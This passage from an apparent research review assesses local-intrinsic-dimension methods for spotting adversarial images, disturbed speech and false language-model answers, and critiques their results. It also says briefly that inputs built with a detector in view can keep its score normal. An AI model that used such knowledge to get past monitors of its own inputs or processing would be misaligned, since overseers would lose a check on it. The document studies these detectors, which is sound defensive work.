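A diffusion model already covers many noise levels, so it can replace all of LIDL's flows. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, use the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a density changes as noise accumulates, to calculate the slope directly at one noise level. Their estimator, FLIPD, is

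N + σ²(tr ∇s(x) + ‖s(x)‖²),

where s is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data. For an ideal denoiser D with Jacobian J, s(x) = (D(x) − x)/σ², and the formula becomes

tr J(x) + ‖D(x) − x‖²/σ².

This estimate links LID to the Jacobian spectrum. If the training data lie evenly on a flat m-dimensional surface, the denoiser keeps changes along the surface and removes changes perpendicular to it. Its Jacobian then has m eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, so its trace is m. The denoiser doesn't move points that are already on the surface, so the second term is zero and the estimate is m. SCOPED, one of the diffusion-based detectors described earlier, combines the same trace and distance differently.

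FLIPD takes 0.13 seconds to estimate the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10.8 seconds for the normal bundle estimator. On artificial data, it ranked points of different dimension correctly in every test. On real images, whose true dimension is unknown, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.88 with the size of the compressed PNG file, while two estimators based on nearest neighbours reached at most 0.44. Its average estimate was about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, which is consistent with digits being simpler than clothing.

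The values themselves are less reliable. Kamkari and colleagues normally choose σ by looking for the bend in the curve after which the estimates stay nearly constant. This worked with fully connected networks but failed with U-Nets, the convolutional networks that most image diffusion models use. Estimates for the same images also depended strongly on the type of network. The researchers suggest using FLIPD for out-of-distribution detection but don't test it.

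### When the slope gives the wrong dimension

Tempczyk and colleagues analyse these methods by treating the added noise as a Wiener process, the random motion of diffusing particles. The diffusion equation relates the change in density over time to its curvature in space, which gives exact formulas for the error. For data on a flat surface, the estimate from LIDL or FLIPD is

m + σ² Δq/q,

where q is the density along the surface after smoothing by the noise and Δq is the sum of its second derivatives. The error is zero where the smoothed density is constant or changes at a steady rate.

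For a standard normal distribution along a line and noise with variance 0.02, the estimate is 0.98 at the centre and 1.15 three standard deviations away, so improbable points appear to have too many dimensions. Near the end of a uniformly filled interval, the estimate falls to about 0.7, and in a cube the errors from each direction add together. A second parallel line can also raise the estimate, by as much as 0.56, when the noise is about as large as the gap between the lines.

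For anomaly detection, the largest error occurs at points off the learned surface. At a distance r from a flat surface, the estimate increases by r²/σ². If r is 0.1 and σ is 0.01, the formula adds 100 dimensions. As with nearest-neighbour estimates, a detector that flagged only low LID would miss such a point. The point's likelihood would be extremely low, though, which is another reason to use both thresholds.

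Reducing the noise level σ would shrink most of these errors for points on the surface, but requires more data. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (Seo, Jeong and Kim, 2026) proves that FLIPD's systematic error is at most of order σ² on smooth, curved m-dimensional surfaces without edges. With n training points, the squared error from sampling is of order 1/(nσ^m), and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. Halving σ cuts the bound on the systematic error to a quarter but multiplies the squared sampling error by 2^m, which is about 1,000 when m is 10 and 10³⁹ when m is 130.

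They also show what FLIPD would compute if the denoiser fitted the training points X_i perfectly:

Σ w_i ‖X_i − x‖² / σ²,

where the weights w_i add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖X_i − x‖²/2σ²). This is a nearest-neighbour method in all but name. Any advantage of a real diffusion model must come from how the network fills the gaps between training images, which the theory doesn't yet cover.

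### Counting eigenvalues instead of adding them

FLIPD adds up all the eigenvalues, so small errors accumulate. If a trained denoiser has an average error of 0.1 in each of 3,000 directions perpendicular to the surface, the estimate is wrong by 300. *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Osada, 2026) therefore counts directions instead. In terms of the denoiser's Jacobian, the method counts the eigenvalues close to 1, with a smooth cut-off at about 0.9.

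Osada tested it on a mixture of curved surfaces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. Its average error was 5 dimensions, compared with 1,241 for FLIPD. On a flat 900-dimensional surface, FLIPD was slightly better, with an error of 8 compared with 12. Osada used U-Nets in these tests, which may partly explain FLIPD's poor result, since Kamkari and colleagues had found that fully connected networks were more suitable for artificial data.

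The estimate still depends on the cut-off, but a user can check how much. Moving the cut-off slightly will barely change the count if almost no eigenvalues lie near it. If many do, the estimate is unreliable and the user should try another noise level. Osada found clear gaps on artificial data but warns that a denoiser trained on complex real images may not reproduce the true spectrum.

Among real photographs, those with the lowest estimates had plain backgrounds or smooth colours, and those with the highest had dense textures and clutter. Most of the two-threshold rule's false alarms may therefore be plain but normal pictures.

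Low LID can also indicate that a diffusion model has memorised a training image, because a memorised image is close to an isolated point in the learned distribution and can vary in few directions. Osada compared near-copies of training images, generated by a CIFAR-10 model, with other images from the same model, and matched the two groups by PNG file size. The estimated LID separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.999.

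This comes closer to detecting an unusual mechanism than the house-number experiments do, because both groups came from the same model and were equally complex. But the estimate depends only on the finished image and the model's learned distribution, so an identical photograph would get the same score. The method doesn't examine the steps the model took to produce the image.

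## Detecting adversarial and corrupted inputs by their local dimension

A diffusion model's estimate of an image's local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the same whichever classifier receives the image, but an estimate from the classifier's own activations depends on how that classifier represents the image. Ma and colleagues introduced the activation-based approach in 2018 to detect adversarial inputs, which often look normal to a person. High LID is the warning sign for these inputs, whereas low LID was the warning sign for the house numbers in the likelihood experiments.

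### Why density can miss an adversarial input

An adversarial change can push an image just off a surface where normal images lie, so its neighbours come from several such surfaces. Density measures can miss this because they record how close the neighbours are, not how fast their number grows with distance.

Ma and colleagues compare a normal and an adversarial point, each with 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19. The two points also have equal kernel densities, which give more weight to nearer neighbours. But the adversarial point's neighbours form a shell around a nearly empty centre. If the number of neighbours grew exactly as the LID estimates of 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial point imply, about nine of the normal point's neighbours would lie within 0.1 of it, compared with only one of the adversarial point's.

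An empty centre can occur simply because the point is isolated, even when there are no extra dimensions. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives bounds showing that LID rises with the size of the change, which fits this explanation. Yet in Ma and colleagues' experiments, random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes hardly raised LID, probably because the network responds strongly to only a few directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so random noise typically has only about 1/55 of its length along any one direction. An adversarial change follows the sensitive directions and moves the representation much further.

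### How the detector works

Ma and colleagues' procedure starts with a trained classifier and has five steps:

1. Take a mini-batch of 100 normal images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make an adversarial version of each image, and a noisy version with a random change of the same size.
3. Run all three versions through the network and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, apply the maximum-likelihood estimator to each image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among the normal images in the batch.
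5. Fit a logistic regression to the estimates, with adversarial images as positives and both normal and noisy images as negatives.

The logistic regression weights each layer's estimate and converts the weighted sum into a probability that the image is adversarial. The CIFAR-10 network supplies 26 estimates per image, because operations such as pooling count as separate layers. The detector scores a new image by comparing it with a batch of normal training images.

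The noisy images are a valuable control because a detector that flagged every altered image would do badly. This makes the test better evidence about the network's processing than most out-of-distribution benchmarks. However, fitting the detector requires examples of anomalies. In the published algorithm, the reference batch also contains the unaltered original of each altered image, which a deployed detector would not have.

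### Results on five attacks

The tests used small convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with accuracies of 99.3%, 84.6% and 92.2%. FGM, the simplest of the five attacks, changes the image once along the gradient. BIM takes repeated small steps. Its BIM-a version stops at the first error, while BIM-b continues for 50 steps. JSMA changes selected pixels, and Opt uses numerical optimization to find a small change that causes an error.

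The table compares the AUROCs of the LID detector with those of a detector that combines kernel density with uncertainty. The second detector estimates uncertainty from how much the prediction varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

| Dataset | Detector | FGM | BIM-a | BIM-b | JSMA | Opt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LID | 0.969 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.992 |
| MNIST | Density and uncertainty | 0.824 | 0.992 | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.954 |
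| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.998 | 0.959 | 0.989 |
| CIFAR-10 | Density and uncertainty | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.989 | 0.889 | 0.938 |
| SVHN | LID | 0.976 | 0.876 | 0.997 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
| SVHN | Density and uncertainty | 0.869 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.932 | 0.907 |

LID did better in all 15 comparisons, though often only slightly. The size of the change doesn't explain which attacks were easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, Opt made the smallest changes, averaging 0.37 in length, and the detector caught them almost perfectly. FGM's changes averaged 2.74, but the detector's AUROC was only 0.824. The matching noise was also larger for FGM, which may have made the noisy images harder to tell from the adversarial ones.

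### High dimension or an undecided classifier?

For the Opt attack on CIFAR-10, LID separated the images best at the softmax layer, where the representation is the list of class probabilities. A high LID there may only mean that the classifier's prediction is uncertain.

Suppose a batch contains ten images from each of ten classes, and the classifier is nearly certain about all of them. Their probability vectors form ten tight clusters. A new normal image joins one cluster, so ten of its 20 nearest neighbours are close, say 0.1 away, and the other ten are about 1.41 away. Its estimated LID is about 0.75. If the classifier gives an adversarial image a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, its 20 nearest neighbours are the images of those two classes, all about 0.71 away. If their distances range evenly from 0.66 to 0.76, the estimated LID is about 14. An adversarial image that the classifier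 confidently puts in the wrong class would join that class's cluster and have a normal LID.

Results in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) fit this account. Lu and colleagues varied an attack setting called confidence, which controls how strongly the network must favour the wrong class. Ma and colleagues had used a value of 0, at which the network only just favours the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, raising the setting from 0 to 20 lowered the AUROC from 0.991 to 0.832 and the share of adversarial images detected from 89% to 43%, even though Lu and colleagues refitted the detector at each setting. The full detector uses every layer, so a near-tie between classes at the softmax layer is probably not the whole explanation.

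The example also shows how much the estimate can depend on batch size. With 1,000 images in the batch, a normal image would have about 100 others from its own class, so its 20 nearest neighbours would all come from its class's cluster. The contrast between nearby and distant neighbours that made its LID so low would disappear. But once Ma and colleagues had chosen a suitable number of neighbours, their best AUROC was higher with batches of 1,000 than with batches of 100.

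### Dependence on the examples used for fitting

Ma and colleagues also fitted the detector to FGM images alone and tested it on the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.823 for BIM-a, 0.916 for BIM-b, 0.899 for JSMA and 0.933 for Opt. They concluded that different attacks produce regions with similar dimensional properties. However, they rescaled the estimates for the test attacks to fit the training data, and this might be difficult for a user who receives unfamiliar inputs one at a time.

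Later tests were much less encouraging. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reports AUROCs of only 0.66 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 for an LID detector fitted to a one-step attack and tested on three others. On MNIST, one AUROC was 0.291, which means the detector usually ranked adversarial images as more normal than unaltered ones. *AED-PADA* (2024) reports that LID detection averaged 69% accuracy on seven unfamiliar attacks on SVHN, with a range of 60% to 88% across attacks.

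Fitting the detector to a wider range of examples did not solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues fitted it to five confidence settings together, the AUROC for the weakest setting on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.991 to 0.842. The detector caught only 45% of the adversarial images at that setting, down from 89%, even though it was fitted to five times as many adversarial examples. A logistic regression has only one weight per layer, so its weights may have to be a compromise if adversarial images of different strengths raise LID at different layers.

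Lu and colleagues also tested adversarial images made for a different network. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught between 1% and 23% of them, but the monitored network still classified 69% to 96% of them correctly, so in most cases the adversarial changes may not have affected its processing much. The failure on MNIST was more serious. With one attack at the highest confidence setting, the network classified only 5% of the images correctly and the detector caught 36%. About 61% of the images fooled the network and went undetected.

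*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) compared eight detectors on four image datasets. The LID detector was weak on very small changes and raised many false alarms when fitted to some attacks. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) found that the LID detector performed poorly in nearly all of the paper's tests. The paper measured performance by average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, because AUROC can look too favourable when anomalies are rare.

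Raghuram and colleagues' own method also uses nearest neighbours, but it accounts for the predicted class. If the network classifies an altered picture of a dog as a ship, the picture's representation may be typical for a dog but very unusual for a ship. LID ignores the predicted class, so it can miss this mismatch. Such a mismatch is close to what mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to find, because it concerns how the model reached a particular answer.

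Inputs made with the detector in view can keep its score normal, a weakness that Raghuram and colleagues note in most current detection methods.

### Noise and attacks in speech models

Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues (2026) applied LID to speech recognition in *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They used their framework, GRIDS, to examine WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, two models that learn to represent speech from unlabelled recordings. Both have 12 layers and produce 768 numbers for each frame, a short stretch of sound. WavLM's training included simulated overlapping speech, while wav2vec 2.0 learned only from clean speech.

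The researchers altered 918 recordings, each 5 to 10 seconds long, with three kinds of ordinary noise: random (Gaussian) noise, the babble of many voices, and a single competing speaker. They also made two kinds of adversarial change, one that disrupts the transcription directly and one that moves the final layer's representations as far as possible. They set the strength of each disturbance by the signal-to-noise ratio. At 0 decibels (dB) the disturbance is as strong as the speech, at 20 dB its amplitude is a tenth of the speech's, and at 40 dB it is a hundredth.

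The first number in each cell below is the increase in WavLM's LID, averaged across layers, and the second is the increase in its word error rate. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. WavLM's word error rate on clean speech was 0.04.

| Disturbance | 0 dB | 20 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on representations | 16.03 / 0.94 | 6.71 / 0.47 | 1.71 / 0.04 |
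| Attack on transcription | 10.51 / 0.84 | 3.42 / 0.20 | 1.42 / 0.03 |
| Competing speaker | 4.63 / 1.00 | 1.49 / 0.10 | 0.43 / 0.00 |
| Babble | 3.50 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.01 | 0.45 / 0.00 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.67 / 0.04 | 1.10 / 0.01 | 0.36 / 0.00 |

Every disturbance raised LID. As the ordinary noise became quieter, LID fell back towards its level on clean speech, particularly in the later layers. With adversarial recordings, LID more often stayed raised in the early layers. The pattern was less clear in wav2vec 2.0, where at every level from 10 to 40 dB a competing speaker raised average LID more than the attack on transcription did.

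LID and word error rate fell together as each disturbance became weaker, so a rise in LID could warn of poor transcription when no correct transcript is available. But LID does not reliably indicate the amount of error across different disturbances. At 0 dB, a competing speaker caused more errors than either attack but raised LID much less. The model may have been transcribing the other speaker in its usual way, which would produce a wrong output without an unusual mechanism. The published error figures also need checking. For ordinary noise, the increases in error are identical to two decimal places for both models in all 15 cases, which is unlikely for two models with such different training.

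### How well the speech detector works

The GRIDS detector is a logistic regression on 12 numbers, one LID estimate per layer. Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each combination of model, attack and noise level. Adversarial recordings were the positives, and recordings with the three kinds of ordinary noise at the same nominal level were the negatives. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all versions of a recording in the same fold, so the detector never trained on another version of a test recording. The table gives the AUROCs and, in parentheses, the percentage of attacks that substantially damaged the transcription.

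| Noise level | WavLM: transcription | WavLM: representations | wav2vec 2.0: transcription | wav2vec 2.0: representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 dB | 1.00 (100) | 1.00 (100) | 1.00 (100) | 1.00 (100) |
| 10 dB | 1.00 (80) | 1.00 (99) | 1.00 (100) | 0.97 (33) |
| 20 dB | 0.97 (28) | 1.00 (73) | 1.00 (78) | 0.85 (2) |
| 30 dB | 0.92 (4) | 1.00 (18) | 0.99 (10) | 0.80 (0) |
| 40 dB | 0.87 (1) | 0.98 (3) | 0.94 (0) | 0.78 (0) |

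The AUROCs range from 0.78 to 1.00, but some of the high values come with many false alarms. For the attack on WavLM's transcription at 30 dB, the AUROC is 0.92, yet catching 95% of the adversarial recordings also flags 43% of the recordings with ordinary noise.

The labels on the two wav2vec 2.0 columns are probably swapped. In the paper's other results at 10 dB, the attack on representations raised the word error rate by 0.90 on average, which is hard to reconcile with its listed success rate of 33%. The attack on transcription raised it by only 0.23, despite a listed success rate of 100%. If the labels are swapped, the attack on representations is easier to detect in both models, as its larger effect on LID would suggest.

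These tests were easier than real monitoring would be. Each detector was trained and tested on the same attack at the same strength, and the image experiments suggest that performance could drop sharply on others. The Gaussian noise was also weaker than its nominal level at low signal-to-noise ratios, because the researchers capped its strength. They did not compare GRIDS with any other detector, so a simpler score might have worked just as well.

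To measure how LID changed, the researchers searched for each frame's neighbours among recordings with the same disturbance, whereas Ma and colleagues compared altered images with normal ones. It is unclear whether the detector's estimates also used neighbours from similarly altered recordings. If they did, a monitor that received a single adversarial recording could not reproduce those estimates.

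The results at 40 dB suggest that GRIDS partly detects unusual sound rather than unusual processing. Attacks at this level almost never damaged WavLM's transcription, but GRIDS still detected them with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.98. The separation was clearest in the early layers, which mainly represent acoustic detail, whereas in Ma and colleagues' image classifier it was clearest at the output.

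## Detecting untruthful answers of language models by their local dimension

A language model can give a fluent but false answer to an ordinary question, without any attack or noise. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) proposed detecting such answers by their local intrinsic dimension (LID), and its detector outperformed the usual measures of uncertainty. Two years later, other researchers tried the method on newer models and found it barely better than guessing.

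### The hypothesis and the method

Yin and colleagues expected true answers to have a low LID because they resemble human language, which has a lot of structure. They argued that when a model makes something up, the text mixes the human distribution behind the prompt with the model's own, and that this mixture should have a higher LID. But a correct answer is also the model's continuation of a human prompt, so the argument works only if correct answers resemble human writing more closely than wrong ones do.

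The detector has four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to 2,000 questions from one dataset.
2. Record the representation of each answer's last token at one layer.
3. Estimate the LID of each representation from its 500 nearest neighbours in the collection.
4. Treat a high LID as a sign that the answer is wrong.

The researchers choose the layer by adding up the LID estimates of all the answers at each layer and taking the layer after the one with the highest total, which requires no labels. But they based this rule on the same four datasets, where detection worked best one or two layers after the LID peak, so it may work less well on new datasets.

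Step 3 uses GeoMLE, a correction to the maximum-likelihood estimator that Gomtsyan and others introduced in 2019. The ordinary estimator's assumption of constant density is doubtful when the neighbourhood contains 500 points. GeoMLE computes the ordinary estimate for several neighbourhood sizes and fits the curve

m̂(R) ≈ m + a₁R + a₂R² + …,

where R is the distance to the farthest neighbour used. The constant m is the estimate for a neighbourhood of radius zero. For example, if the ordinary estimates are 8, 7 and 6 at radii of 1, 2 and 3, a straight line through them gives m = 9. The method repeats the estimates on random resamples of the data and gives less weight to neighbourhood sizes where they vary a lot. In four tests on artificial data with 10 or 20 dimensions, GeoMLE was closer to the truth than the ordinary estimator every time.

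The four question-answering datasets were CoQA and TydiQA, which supply a passage to read, and TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which test the model's own knowledge. On Llama-2-7B, LID estimated with GeoMLE had an average AUROC of 0.746. The ordinary LID estimator reached 0.737, so GeoMLE contributed little. The best competing method, semantic entropy, averaged 0.694. It samples ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how uncertain the model is between the groups. On Llama-2-13B, GeoMLE averaged 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736.

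These averages come from prompts without worked examples. When the prompt included five examples, LID lost most of its advantage. On HotpotQA, the two methods were practically tied on the smaller model (0.729 and 0.728), and semantic entropy was ahead on the larger one (0.781 to 0.769).

### Signs that the score was not local

Some of Yin and colleagues' other results suggest that their score did not measure the dimension of a small neighbourhood. Five hundred neighbours are a quarter of the collection, and detection kept improving with more neighbours, peaking when their number approached the size of the whole collection. With that many neighbours, a high estimate may only mean that an answer's representation is far from all the others, as in the earlier worked example.

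The researchers also took the neighbours from a different dataset, for instance by comparing trivia answers with answers about a passage. The AUROC never fell below 0.72 and sometimes rose slightly. This helps users who have no matching reference data. But the fine structure around each answer should differ between datasets, so the score probably doesn't depend on it. A simpler score, such as the distance from the average representation, might have worked as well.

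Yin and colleagues tested the mixing hypothesis by giving the model the first part of a correct answer and letting it continue. In one example, which asked who played the title role in the Flint films, the model was given "James" and continued with "Garner" instead of "Coburn". The LID at the last token was 6.98 for this hybrid answer, 5.05 for the model's own wrong answer, John Cusack, and 4.79 for the correct answer. The hybrid had the highest last-token LID in all five published examples. However, several hybrids ended in odd fragments such as "Smeda" and "Bertiel", which might have a high LID even if the model had written the whole answer.

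### A re-test on newer models

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao et al., 2026) compares the LID method with others on five question-answering datasets. LID's average AUROC was 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The best method averaged 0.725 and 0.853 on the same two models. It used probes, small networks that learn to predict from one layer's representations whether an answer is correct.

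The probes had a large advantage, because they were trained on 9,000 labelled answers to questions from the same dataset, whereas LID needs no labels. But the ranking was the opposite in Yin and colleagues' experiments, where a classifier trained on 3,000 labelled answers averaged only 0.614 on Llama-2-7B, well below LID.

The choice of datasets doesn't explain the drop, because three of them appear in both papers. The table gives the LID method's AUROCs on these three. The Llama-2-7B figures come from Yin and colleagues and the others from the re-test. The columns marked "cut" show the results when Wang and colleagues used only the first sentence of each answer.

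| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1, cut | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.506 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.552 | 0.559 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.499 | 0.555 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.507 | 0.560 | 0.525 | 0.526 |

The re-test differed from the original in several other ways. Yin and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, while both models in the re-test had been. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer. Wang and colleagues counted it as correct if it matched exactly or, failing that, if another language model judged it correct. The answers in Yin and colleagues' published examples are 3 to 14 tokens long, whereas the re-test allowed up to 30. Both papers used the same rule for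 choosing a layer, but it may have selected layers in different parts of the network.

### Text after the answer

After answering the question, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, the model named the Ozark Mountains and repeated this until the limit cut it off mid-sentence. Other answers changed the subject or contradicted themselves. Mistral-7B-Instruct usually stopped after one sentence.

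This is a problem for any method that examines the last token, because that token's representation also reflects the word where the text stopped. Osman and colleagues found clustering by final word, so an answer that breaks off at "of" may have other answers that break off at "of" as its neighbours, whether they are right or wrong.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues use a simple program that cuts off each answer after its first full stop, ignoring those in decimals, abbreviations and initials. On the Llama model, this raised the probes' average AUROC from 0.725 to 0.875 and EigenScore's from 0.550 to 0.776. LID's rose only from 0.530 to 0.584. (EigenScore here samples several answers to a question and uses the eigenvalues of their representations' covariance to measure how much they vary. It is unrelated to the diffusion method of the same name.) The changes on Mistral were smaller, as one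 would expect from its shorter answers, and LID's AUROC rose from 0.558 to 0.563.

The estimated dimension of the representations hardly changed after the cut, although correct and incorrect answers became easier to separate. On TriviaQA, a measure of the variance between the two groups relative to the variance within them rose from 0.0013 to 0.0185. So the representations contain information about correctness, but it seems to lie more in their positions than in the number of dimensions they fill.

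Cutting an answer at the first full stop has a drawback if the model later reverses its answer. When asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the Llama model began with "No." and ended with "So the answer is yes", which is correct. A detector given the cut answer would assess only the initial "No."

### What could explain the drop

LID stayed close to chance when the answers were cut shorter, which rules out trailing text as the main cause. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they used GeoMLE, but that can't explain much either, because leaving it out lowered performance by only about 0.01 in the original experiments. They also do not give the number of neighbours, which could matter more.

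Different labels are a less likely explanation than they first appear, because changing the labels while keeping the model the same made little difference. Yin and colleagues relabelled the Llama-2-7B answers with a model that checks whether the reference answer implies the generated one. The AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.735 on CoQA and rose from 0.771 to 0.781 on TriviaQA. However, the checker may share word overlap's bias against long answers. A short reference such as "1813" does not strictly imply a sentence that also names a book and its author, so the checker could reject that sentence even if it is correct.

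Layer choice probably explains part of the drop. In Llama-2-7B, average LID rose to a single peak in the middle layers. In the newer models, Wang and colleagues often found a second, higher peak near the output, so a rule based on the maximum can select a very late layer. They report that the layer chosen for LID was often considerably worse than the best one. But in the original experiments, LID worked at the layer the rule selected, and the rule used no labels. A user who needs labels to find the right layer might as well use them to train a probe.

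Another possibility is that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow instructions, removed the signal. Yin and colleagues found that average LID tended to rise during this training. That alone would not affect detection if LID rose equally for true and false answers, but neither paper compares the LID of true and false answers before and after instruction tuning on the same model. Running the original method on Llama-2-7B with a judge's labels, and then on an instruction-tuned version of the model, would separate several of these explanations.

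Another possibility is that the original score partly detected whether an answer had ended. Yin and colleagues observed that LID fell sharply at the end of reference answers but not at the end of the model's wrong ones. If wrong answers in their data were more often rambling or incomplete, LID at the last token would reflect this. Cutting every answer at a full stop would then remove the difference, which fits the weak results after the cut.

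### Labels that reward short answers

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, show how labels based on word overlap can inflate a detector's score. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Precision is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the generated answer, recall is its length divided by that of the reference, and the F1 score combines the two. If the reference is one word and an answer of n words contains it,

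F1 = 2/(n + 1).

For instance, the reference answer to the question of when *Pride and Prejudice* was written is "1813". The reply "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" has 12 words, so its score is 2/13, or about 0.15. Janiak and colleagues used the common threshold of 0.3, which accepts a correct reply to a question with a one-word reference answer only if the reply has at most five words. Yin and colleagues' threshold of 0.5 would allow only three.

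On NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, ROUGE-L counted 7.8% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers as correct, while a language-model judge counted 39.0% as correct. So the judge counted as correct at least a third of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled wrong. On 200 of these answers, human annotators agreed with the judge much more than with ROUGE-L. But the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so it doesn't show how often ROUGE-L is wrong in general.

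Such labels favour any detector that gives long answers a high score. One such detector is the effective rank of an answer's token representations, which can't exceed the number of tokens. Its correlation with answer length was 0.76 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.80 on Mistral. The table shows AUROCs averaged over three datasets, for prompts without worked examples.

| Score | Llama: ROUGE-L | Llama: judge | Mistral: ROUGE-L | Mistral: judge |
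|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

With either kind of label, effective rank was no better than counting tokens. Janiak and colleagues, who adapted it as a detector, present this as a negative result. They had expected false answers to have a low rank, but false answers tended to be longer, and longer answers had a higher rank. EigenScore was only slightly better than length, while semantic entropy remained clearly better under the judge's labels. When the prompt included five examples, the average length of several sampled answers reached 0.721 and 0.713, so length can be a strong baseline even with better labels.

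The judge labels a refusal to answer as a hallucination. With five examples in the prompt, the Llama model refused 924 of the 4,150 questions from SQuAD, the third dataset. A detector could score considerably better by recognising refusals, which are usually easy to spot and are not false statements.

Janiak and colleagues did not test LID, and its estimate from a single last token has no built-in limit that depends on length. Their results therefore don't establish that length explains Yin and colleagues' findings, but they do mean that ruling it out requires a comparison.

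### Newer scores with the same weakness

*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) puts the representations of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and counts the singular values that are within a chosen factor of the largest. The researchers expected a false claim to add directions to the matrix, because the model would also represent evidence against it. With the best layer chosen for each of three models, the AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on a collection of texts with factual errors and 0.57 to 0.62 on summaries.

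The count can't exceed the number of tokens. Length can also affect the labels, because a text counts as hallucinated if it contains at least one error. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing an error, the chance that a text contains at least one is 41% with five sentences and 65% with ten. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that length could affect the score and call for separate results at different lengths.

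*Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (Ettori, 2026) describes EigenTrack, a detector that follows the eigenvalues of a model's activations as the model writes. A small recurrent network learns to recognise hallucinations from 22 summaries of the spectrum, and the best version reached AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.94 on seven models. Ettori produced hallucinations by pairing passages with unrelated questions. The normal cases used questions that belonged to the passage, so the detector may partly have recognised the mismatch. It was near chance on the first few tokens and improved quickly over the next 8 to 16, which suggests the information came from the answer as it developed. But an answer to an irrelevant question would probably look different even if true.

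EigenTrack also shows the need to check activation norms, the lengths of the activation vectors. The eigenvalues in each window add up to the average squared norm. On hallucinated text, the spectrum was flatter, but the sum of the leading eigenvalues and the median eigenvalue were both higher. Larger activations could explain both increases, and a detector could measure activation norms without computing eigenvalues.

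### The controls a geometric detector needs

These results suggest comparing any geometric score with answer length, activation norm and the probability the model assigned to its own words. Length matters here because of the labels and the limit on rank.

Lengthening a single representation changes a nearest-neighbour estimate of its LID, although multiplying every representation by the same number does not. Suppose three reference vectors have length 10 and cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with a new vector. If the new vector also has length 10, its distances to them are 4.5, 7.7 and 10.0, and the maximum-likelihood estimate is 1.9. If it has the same direction but length 20, the distances are 11.8, 14.8 and 17.3, and the estimate rises to 3.7.

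When a model's output probabilities leave the next word uncertain, its representations may well be unusual too. A geometric score that only measures this uncertainty is redundant, since getting the probabilities takes almost no extra computation. LID outperformed a measure of uncertainty in 2024, but that result does not show that LID adds information to that measure.

The simplest way to check whether the score reflects only answer length is to calculate its AUROC from pairs of correct and incorrect answers that have nearly the same length. If it does, the AUROC will be about 0.5. The same method works for norm and probability, but few pairs will match on all three. To control for all three together, a researcher can fit one model to the controls and another to the controls and the geometric score, then compare their AUROCs on new questions. This requires labels even if the detector itself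 does not.

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, carried out a thorough comparison of this kind, using a classifier fitted to a language model's full activation vectors instead of a geometric score. Their baseline combined the answer's length and format, its text, the prompt, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. They tested two models on cybersecurity questions, with these AUROCs:

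| Task and model | Activations alone | Baseline | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.944 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Recalling identifiers, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.915 | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.829 | 0.820 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.806 |

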